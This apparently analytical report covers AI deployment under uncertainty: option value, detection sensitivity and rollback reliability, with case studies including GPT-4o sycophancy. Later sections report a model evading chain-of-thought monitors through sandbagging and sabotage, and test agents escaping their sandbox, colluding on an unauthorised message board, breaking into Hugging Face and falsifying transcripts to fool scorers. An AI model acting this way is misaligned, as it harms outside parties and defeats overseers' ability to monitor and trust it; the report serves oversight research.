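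A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. If the benign model brought benefits of 20 a year, the quasi-option value would rise to 10, but releasing now would be worth 22 and waiting only 16. Arrow and Fisher, quoted in *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), made the same point. They wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which people should then balance "against costs in the usual way".

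In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann estimated the effect for a remote part of Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. The future benefits of developing the land averaged $3.1 billion, against $0.8 billion for preserving it. Even so, the chance to learn what the plant was worth added $328 million to the value of waiting. So the planner should develop at once only if the immediate benefits of doing so exceeded those of preserving the land by more than $328 million. Some of the figures were hypothetical, but the example shows that learning can be valuable even when preservation looks like the worse choice.

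For simplicity, the release example assumes that the developer knows the probabilities, that next year's benefits count as much as this year's, and that a loss of 50 is five times as bad as a gain of 10 is good. It also assumes that delay does no harm beyond the lost benefits.

### What a rollback is worth

Now suppose the developer can detect the harm and reverse enough of it to keep the loss to 5. Releasing now is worth

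0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15

Waiting is still worth 8, so a developer with a dependable rollback should release. If the rollback works only with probability *r* and the loss is 50 when it fails, releasing now is worth 6 + 9*r*. That exceeds 8 when *r* is above about 0.22.

If a failed rollback meant a loss of 50, a rollback that works only one time in four would be good enough, which seems too lenient. The result depends heavily on the size of the losses. If the loss were 500, the rollback would have to work about 93% of the time. The four-step response described earlier, with its 66% chance of success, would easily be good enough in the first case but not in the second.

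The harm that remains after a successful rollback matters as much as the chance that the rollback succeeds. If that harm still amounts to a loss of 40, as it might if most of the damage occurs before anyone notices, even a rollback that is certain to succeed only makes releasing as good as waiting. The developer needs evidence for both figures.

### When only use reveals the danger

The case for waiting assumes that the developer can learn the truth without releasing the model. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this independent learning, as when botanists study a wild plant without clearing the land it grows on. With dependent learning, only the activity itself provides the information. An oil company, for instance, may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed.

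Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning, which happens whether or not a project goes ahead, was often the more relevant kind for environmental decisions. AI involves both independent learning and learning that comes only from release. A developer can test before release whether a model knows how to make a dangerous virus, but it may learn only from real use that people are becoming dependent on a chat assistant.

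If the developer can learn the truth only through use, waiting is worth 0. A year later it would face the same odds with one less year of benefits. Releasing now is still worth 6, but a pilot would be better. Suppose the developer releases the model to 10% of users for the first year, and this reveals the truth. A benign model brings benefits of 1 in the first year and 10 in the second, and a harmful one causes a loss of 5:

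0.8 × (1 + 10) − 0.2 × 5 = 7.8

This calculation assumes that harm scales with exposure, so that a pilot with a tenth of the users causes a tenth of the harm. That is reasonable if the model gives wrong medicine doses, but not if it gives instructions for making a virus, because a single pilot user could publish them. If a harmful model causes the full loss of 50 even in a pilot, the pilot is worth −1.2, and the developer would do better never to release the model.

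The pilot must also reveal whether the model is harmful. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes a much less favourable assumption, that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of possible use that has gone ahead. A 10% pilot would then miss a harmful model nine times in ten. Under that assumption, the best choice in the example is to release the model to 90% of users, which is worth 6.1. By contrast, if even the smallest pilot revealed whether the model was harmful, the developer should make the pilot as small as possible. A small pilot may reveal a frequent fault but miss one that affects a single conversation in 100,000.

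A pilot is also useless if the developer will expand it whatever the result. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, draws on earlier research to warn that a series of decisions contains a real option only if the firm has a credible right to choose later, a limit on its losses and a meaningful decision still to make. If the developer in the example would go on to a full release regardless, its pilot is worth −1.2. Anyone judging such a plan can ask what result would make the developer stop.

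### Whether learning should speed up adoption

Gans uses a two-period model to study how widely a society should adopt AI, comparing learning through use with learning in a laboratory. Each entry in the table compares the best level of adoption in the first period with what it would be if society could not learn. An optimist here would adopt AI even without learning more, and a pessimist would not.

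| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt faster |
| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists do not change |

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but, if harmful, also does damage worth 50 in each. A society that could not learn whether AI is harmful should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If full adoption in the first period reveals the truth, and society can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 33%, because society risks the damage for only one period and can keep the benefit in the second if AI proves harmless.

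This is the best economic argument for detect-and-revert, but Gans's reversible case optimistically assumes that society recognises the harm by the end of the first period and that stopping prevents all further damage. Leaded petrol, for example, met neither condition. Gans does recommend preparing measures to limit the harm, such as better cybersecurity.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion because they assume that society learns about the danger simply as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may cause a disaster. Some sectors will be unable to switch back. When the potential damage is large, a sector should adopt the new technology only if

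extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (future output and damage at stake)

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if it is dangerous, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.

In the numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%, and the yearly damage is one to five times a sector's output. If no disaster happens, *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

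In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. They chose the numbers to illustrate the theory, so the 40 and 60 years aren't forecasts.

A detect-and-revert developer is in effect claiming that *η* is close to zero. The right-hand side of the inequality is then also close to zero, and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology is more productive. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone recognises a disaster the moment it arrives, and that sectors able to switch back do so at once and at no cost. Their model therefore leaves out the harm that occurs during the response time. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about the danger,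 but leave that for future work.

Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. One proposed remedy is a tax equal to the expected damage that a firm ignores, which would be higher where switching back is less likely. Alternatively, a regulator could let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and make high-risk ones wait. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) likewise finds that an unregulated market is unlikely to handle the risks in the way best for society. A developer's decision to release is therefore weak evidence that releasing is better than waiting, since other people may bear most of the loss if the decision is wrong.

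### Speed limits and the pace of safety research

More recent models combine the two kinds of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider a regulator that knows less than the firm it regulates. The firm may also gain more from success than society does, or suffer less from failure. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how much the firm can scale up its technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself and adjusts it as new evidence arrives.

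The cap works because it limits how fast a reckless firm can go but still lets a firm that privately learns of a danger slow down. A staged rollout can work the same way if evidence determines when the next stage begins. Under the similar policy in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the limits should change only when the regulator's own beliefs change, so a developer's private confidence would not be enough to widen a release.

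Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a firm can never scale its technology back down. Their result therefore supports limits on exposure when nobody can reverse a release, but it does not show how far a regulator could relax those limits for a firm that can reliably do so.

Waiting can also give researchers time to make a model safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds that the value of proposals to slow down frontier AI depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed limit allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task at least 17 months.

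The laboratory in the scenario has 30 months before a rival might overtake it. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the task takes 34 months, and the laboratory can't meet both the safety limit and the deadline. If the research is productive enough, one policy reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Under that policy, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. These numbers depend on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

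### When better information calls for less caution

The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting to learn more is not always a reason for a developer to be more cautious now. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also warned that some conclusions about quasi-option value need to be modified when people can choose partial development.

Suppose a factory discharges waste into a lake. The fish will die out if the total exceeds a limit, which is equally likely to be 100 or 200 tonnes. The factory will run for two years, and its owner won't take any chance of killing the fish. If the owner never learns the limit, the factory has to stay within 100 tonnes. It produces the most by discharging 50 tonnes each year, because each extra tonne discharged in a year adds a little less to that year's output than the one before.

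If the factory will learn the limit after the first year, it should be less cautious and discharge more waste in that year, because it can adjust later without crossing the limit. The best amount is about 63 tonnes if its output is proportional to the square root of its waste. If the limit turns out to be 200, it can discharge another 137 tonnes in the second year. If the limit is 100, it can cut back to 37 tonnes and the fish will survive.

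Economists disagree about how often this happens. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted class of preferences makes people more cautious regardless of what they expect to learn. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people strongly prefer to spread benefits evenly over time, as in the factory example.

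The prospect of learning more favours waiting in the simple case, where a developer must choose between full release and no release and a permanent loss is at stake. A developer deciding how many users to admit may be more like the factory, provided it can cut back before the harm becomes permanent. It would need evidence that it can respond that quickly.

### The cost of delay

In the release example, waiting beats releasing by only 2. If waiting would cause permanent damage worth more than 2, such as the closure of a hospital that the model could have kept open, the developer should release the model now.

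In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people should be willing to pay something to keep their options open when a harm would be irreversible and they expect to learn more. But he added that precautions can be irreversible too. A country that spends heavily on cutting greenhouse gases cannot get the money back if climate change turns out to be mild. Regulators therefore have to look for irreversible losses from precautions as well as from the harms they are meant to prevent.

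Sunstein proposed a separate principle for catastrophes, under which special precautions can make sense even if nobody can reliably estimate their probability. In the release example, if the chance of harm is 10%, releasing now is worth 13 and waiting is worth 9. If the chance is 25%, releasing now is worth 2.5 and waiting is worth 7.5. A developer who can't tell which probability is closer to the truth can't use expected value to decide whether to wait.

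In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much stronger case against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a successful superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He assumes it would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. On that assumption, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97%.

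The result depends on the gain in lifespan being enormous. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would fall to about 33%. Bostrom also counts only people already alive, so his calculation leaves out the loss of all future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the argument for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, though he is one of the existing people Bostrom's calculation is meant to benefit.

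Even Bostrom finds that some delay is often worthwhile when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

Delay may also fail to stop the people it targets. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers whether a developer should publish the weights of a model that both attackers and defenders could use. Publication is irreversible, which favours waiting. But well-funded attackers may steal the weights or find a comparable model elsewhere, while defenders with less money have to wait.

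In Commey's baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to obtain a substitute and defenders about 1.43. After one year, attackers have about a 61% chance of having one, and defenders about 50%. Withholding the model therefore gives attackers an advantage, but it also keeps the model from casual misusers, who would gain most from free access. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted publication, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. A developer who argues that waiting would mainly help attackers should therefore estimate how soon each group could get a comparable model without the release.

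## Checking how soon failures would be noticed

A rollback helps little if most of the harm occurs before anyone notices the failure. Anyone who knows how often a harmful event leads someone to act (the detection sensitivity) can estimate how many people a failure will harm before someone acts.

### Harm before the first alert

Let *s* be the detection sensitivity and *m* the number of harmful events that a fault causes on average over some period. The fault then produces *s* × *m* alerts on average. If the events are independent of each other, the chance of getting no alert at all is

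e^(−*s* × *m*)

where e is about 2.718. This chance falls to 5% when *s* × *m* reaches about 3. For a 95% chance of at least one alert, people must therefore go on using the system until

expected harmful events = 3 ÷ *s*

If half of all harmful events raise an alert, that is six events. If one in 100 does, it is 300.

A rarer failure takes longer to detect, but it harms the same number of people before the alarm. Suppose a chat service handles ten million conversations a day and has a sensitivity of 0.5. A fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 will cause six harmful events in about an hour and a half. A fault that affects one in ten million will take six days to cause as many.

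The first alert usually comes sooner than this. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it comes on average at the second harmful event (1 ÷ *s*). A developer who quotes this average gives only a third of the number needed for 95% confidence.

Rarity does reduce the harm that occurs after the alarm, while the developer investigates and corrects the fault. A cautious estimate of the total is

harm before correction = 3 ÷ *s* + (daily harms × days from alert to correction)

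The company that gave out wrong medicine doses received the pharmacist's letter after about 125 of them. That suggests a sensitivity of around 0.8%, although a single letter is weak evidence. At that sensitivity, it would take 375 wrong doses to give a 95% chance of an alert, so a similar fault could easily go unnoticed for nearly four days. The 23 hours from the letter to the completed rollback would add another 96 wrong doses, bringing the total to about 470.

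The company's claim would fail even with perfect detection, because the 96 wrong doses after the alarm already exceed its limit of 50 people. If the company could investigate and roll back in six hours, about 25 people would receive a wrong dose in that time. That would leave 25 for the period before the alarm, so the company would need a sensitivity of at least 12% (3 ÷ 25).

A staged rollout helps less than the earlier calculation suggested. If only 5% of users had the new model, the harm after the alarm would fall from 96 wrong doses to about five. But it would still take 375 wrong doses, over 75 days, to give a 95% chance of an alert. To harm fewer people before the alarm, the company has to make the alarm more sensitive, for example by checking doses automatically or giving pharmacists a quick way to report errors.

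### Waiting for more than one alert

Few companies can investigate every complaint, so staff may wait for several similar ones before investigating. This table gives the number of harmful events a developer should expect before it has a 95% chance of receiving enough alerts.

| Alerts needed before anyone acts | Half of events raise an alert | One in 20 does | One in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 60 | 300 |
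| 2 | 9 | 95 | 474 |
| 3 | 13 | 126 | 630 |
| 5 | 18 | 183 | 915 |
| 10 | 31 | 314 | 1,571 |

Waiting for a third alert roughly doubles the harm, and waiting for a tenth multiplies it by five. Waiting may still be sensible if most single alerts are false, but the developer should include the extra harm in its claim.

The table assumes that somebody keeps count of similar alerts, even when they arrive far apart. Many alarms instead depend on how many alerts arrive in a day, and these can completely miss a failure that produces few alerts. Suppose the company receives about 100 mistaken complaints about doses daily. The number varies by around ten from day to day, so staff investigate only when it passes 130. A fault that gives 100 people a wrong dose each day, of whom one complains, raises the average to 101. Staff would almost never notice the difference, and the fault could continue for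 years.

### Measuring sensitivity

A developer can estimate its sensitivity by planting failures and counting how many lead to action. For example, it could insert 20 wrong doses into the conversations that its monitoring software reads, without telling the staff on duty. If ten of them lead someone to open an investigation, the best estimate of *s* is 0.5. But 20 is a small sample, and the true figure could be as low as 0.3. A cautious estimate is therefore that ten people would be harmed before an alert, rather than six.

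Planted failures do not test whether real customers would complain. To test that, the company could ask pharmacists to read a random sample of conversations about medicine, then check how many of the errors they find had already triggered an alert. The sample would have to be large if errors are rare.

An average sensitivity can also hide a kind of failure that the monitor never detects. Suppose a monitor detects every wrong dose but never detects encouragement to stop taking a medicine, and the two faults are equally common. Its average sensitivity is 0.5, which would suggest an alert within six harmful events, but the second fault will never trigger one however often it occurs. A developer should therefore estimate sensitivity separately for each kind of failure, and assume it is zero for any kind that nothing measures.

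### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem before release.

The update had done well in offline tests, which check a model's answers to prepared questions. OpenAI had then run an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

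The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The full response took about five days from the start of the rollout, and more than half of that time passed before OpenAI changed the system prompt.

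OpenAI's release process did not measure sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. Flattering answers can do well on all of these measures, so a longer test with more users would probably have made OpenAI even more confident in the wrong conclusion.

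OpenAI had also started using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the rollback, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The same kind of feedback guided both the training and the test, so the test was poorly suited to finding problems the training had introduced.

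The testers did notice something, but an alert that nobody acts on does not count towards detection sensitivity. A company that cancelled every release over a vague feeling might never release anything, but here waiting would have done little harm, because users already had a working model. OpenAI could have spent another week finding out what was bothering the testers.

OpenAI discovered the problem within days largely because it was so widespread. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Suppose one in 100 of them received an answer that week endorsing a rash decision, and only one in 10,000 of those answers led to a complaint that reached the right team. The chance of an alert would reach 95% after 30,000 such answers, which would take about an hour. Quick detection of a very common fault is therefore weak evidence that a developer would notice a rare one.

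OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and agreed to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. The new tests will help with sycophancy, but the next problem may again be something nobody measures. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers to give feedback before launch. People who know they are testing a new model are more likely to report something odd, so this should raise sensitivity. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

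### When a model's reasoning is harder to monitor

People could recognise flattery once they looked for it. Other failures are harder to find because a misuser or the model itself is hiding them. To catch a model hiding failures, developers increasingly rely on monitoring its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. A second model reads this reasoning and flags signs of deception or sabotage.

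OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

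OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

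Those flags are hard to interpret on their own because their number depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80% of cases, giving 80 flags. If Astra receives 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80% of cases, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40%. OpenAI's separate alignment tests make the first explanation more likely, but they don't rule out a mixture of the two.

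A developer therefore can't assume that a sensitivity measured on one model applies to the next. If *s* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the expected number of harmful events before a likely alert rises from about four to about eight. The developer should also measure sensitivity when the model is trying to avoid detection, as OpenAI did, because a monitor that catches careless misbehaviour may miss deliberate misbehaviour.

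### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat.

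METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

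| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through that service without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and gaining internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
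| 5 July | After the service crashes, staff discover that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests using a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
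| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its software used AI to sort through security data and found a pattern of suspicious signals. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

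Meanwhile, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login details it had found while investigating its own systems (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

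In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which caused the alert on 19 July. But if the agents had stopped after breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

The length of the delay depends on which event counts as the start of the failure. The alert came eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face, eleven and a half days after they regained internet access, and nearly eight weeks after they first reached the internet without permission. A developer reporting its response time has a reason to choose the latest starting point. The earliest is more useful because by then the agents had already escaped the limits meant to contain them.

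OpenAI had received warnings during those eight weeks. A team noticed the message board in May, more than six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders responsible for the response in July did not grasp its importance. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the tool raised an alert and staff correctly identified the source, but they let the test continue. A developer that counts alerts instead of actions would count this as a successful detection.

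Even after the alert that led to action, OpenAI took about five and a half hours on 19 July to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents did more damage by reading 956 stored secrets, including login details for the company's own security monitoring tool. At Hugging Face, they had gone from controlling one part of a server to several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so a monitoring team that read its alerts once a day would have been too slow.

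OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new rule for the most serious alerts. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as a safety case does. Under this rule, if the system had rated the alert as serious enough, the staff on duty on 27 June could not have let the test continue merely because they knew where the activity came from.

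OpenAI already had software that monitored models' chains of thought, but it was not running on these tests. Its sensitivity there was zero, however well it worked elsewhere. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, and it used what it had learned to improve the monitor used in its review, so an unfamiliar failure would be harder to catch.

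Some agents also falsified the records of their actions. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The true share is probably higher, because METR's search missed several cases its researchers knew about. The examples METR saw were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately see, but METR reports that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it reviewed. A developer who relies on records that agents can alter should test whether its monitor detects the changes.

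METR's researchers did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent details that make it look bad, though it may have left some out. OpenAI also says its public products have safeguards that it had switched off for these tests and that would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The delays therefore do not show how quickly OpenAI would notice a failure in ChatGPT.

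They do show that people outside a company can be exposed to a model before its release. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. A developer that starts monitoring on launch day would miss failures like these, so its detection claim should cover internal tests too.

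## Assuring the recovery mechanism before it is needed

Noticing a failure helps only if the developer's recovery mechanism then works, and most of that mechanism sits idle until something goes wrong.

Suppose a developer admits that it doesn't know how often its new model will fail, but says that harm will stay within a limit because it will correct every failure in time. The first serious failure will then be the first real test of the correction. If the correction doesn't work, users will suffer the same harm as if there had been no plan to correct failures. The developer therefore needs good reason to trust its recovery mechanism before it exposes anyone to the model.

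Relying on confidence in the recovery mechanism instead of the model can still be worthwhile. A rollback is much simpler than a language model, and developers can practise it as often as they like without waiting for a disaster.

### How often a rollback fails when needed

Fire pumps and emergency valves also spend most of their lives idle, and may be broken for months before anyone finds out. Engineers measure this risk with the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective mechanism does not work when someone calls on it. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, gives formulas for it. In the simplest case,

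average probability of failure on demand ≈ hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

The recovery mechanism works just after a successful test. The chance that it has since broken rises steadily until the next test, so the average chance over the interval is about half its value at the end.

Suppose the software that restores an old model silently breaks once every two years on average, perhaps because an engineer moves a file it needs. If the company tests the software every six months and repairs any fault it finds, the software will be broken about 12.5% of the time (0.5 failures per year × 0.5 years between tests ÷ 2). With monthly tests, it will be broken about 2% of the time. If the company never tests it, there is a 63% chance that it will be broken after two years.

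The standard's lowest grade for rarely used safety functions requires a probability of failure below 10%, so the company would pass if it tested monthly but not if it tested every six months. To meet the next grade, which requires less than 1%, it would have to test about every two weeks.

The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden fault. Suppose the monthly drill restores the old model on spare machines but never on the live service, so it finds only 80% of faults, and the company tests everything once every two years. The faults the drill can find add 1.7 percentage points to the probability of failure, and the others add 10. The total is nearly 12%, only slightly lower than it would be with one complete test every six months.

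It also assumes that the mechanism breaks for reasons unrelated to the failure it has to correct. This assumption would be false if an update made the model give wrong medicine doses and changed how the service stores conversations, so that the old model could no longer read them. To catch this, the company would have to practise rolling back from each new release before giving it to users.

### When two layers share a weakness

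A second layer of protection helps, but often less than people expect. Suppose the company has a rollback and a separate switch that turns off medical answers, and each fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, they fail together 1% of the time.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as an outage of the login system that engineers need for either one. The shared cause disables both layers 1% of the time, and they fail together for separate reasons about 0.8% of the time (0.09 × 0.09), for a total of about 1.8%. If half of the failures had a shared cause, the total would be over 5%, and adding the second layer would only roughly halve the risk.

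The timing of tests matters too. If the company tests both layers on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Even with no shared cause, they would then fail together about 1.3% of the time instead of 1%. Alternating the tests would reduce this to about 0.8% without adding any tests.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from a software failure on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. Knight had installed an update in stages over several days, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused a setting that had once switched the old code on. When the market opened, the server began sending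 orders without tracking how many it had already filled, and turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 45 minutes.

Knight's staff tried to find the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was in effect a rollback, and it made the problem worse because the old code on those servers then ran too. The previous version had been safe only while no order used the old setting. A developer who plans to roll back should therefore test the earlier version under current conditions, including any changes to the software around it.

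Knight could have disconnected the system from the market, but had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do so. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. One of Knight's trading groups already had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their limits, but the system that failed had no similar safeguard.

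An earlier recovery drill at Knight had also gone wrong. The drill took place over a weekend in October 2011, and on Monday morning one trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added a check to its list for future drills, but the SEC found that Knight never considered whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems. The drill was still a good idea, but a company should plan how to end one safely.

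### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

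Pulling over was the recovery mechanism. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company's cars would pull out of traffic after many kinds of collision and stay still after others. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over.

Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the term refers only to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the risk is not minimal. After a minor bump, pulling over to the side of the road is usually safer than stopping in the middle, but not when a person is under the car.

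The car had lost track of the woman shortly before hitting her. Its diagnosis of the collision depended on that tracking, so the same weakness contributed to both the crash and the wrong recovery. An AI developer runs a similar risk if it lets a model decide how to respond to its own failure.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that after such a collision the car should at least have needed their approval before moving again. It stopped when it did only because the trapped woman caused a wheel to slip, which triggered a different protection. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

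Cruise paused its driverless fleet 24 days after the crash. It had spent about three weeks studying how the fault could recur, and then estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company needed that study to design a good correction, but could have paused the fleet without it.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had trouble showing that a correction had worked. Software it deployed widely in September 2025 caused some of its robotaxis to pass stopped school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars first slowed or stopped, then moved off because the software wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected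 vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and knew of no collisions caused by the fault.

Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the new software. But on 12 January 2026, long after the installation had finished, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus, as did five human drivers.

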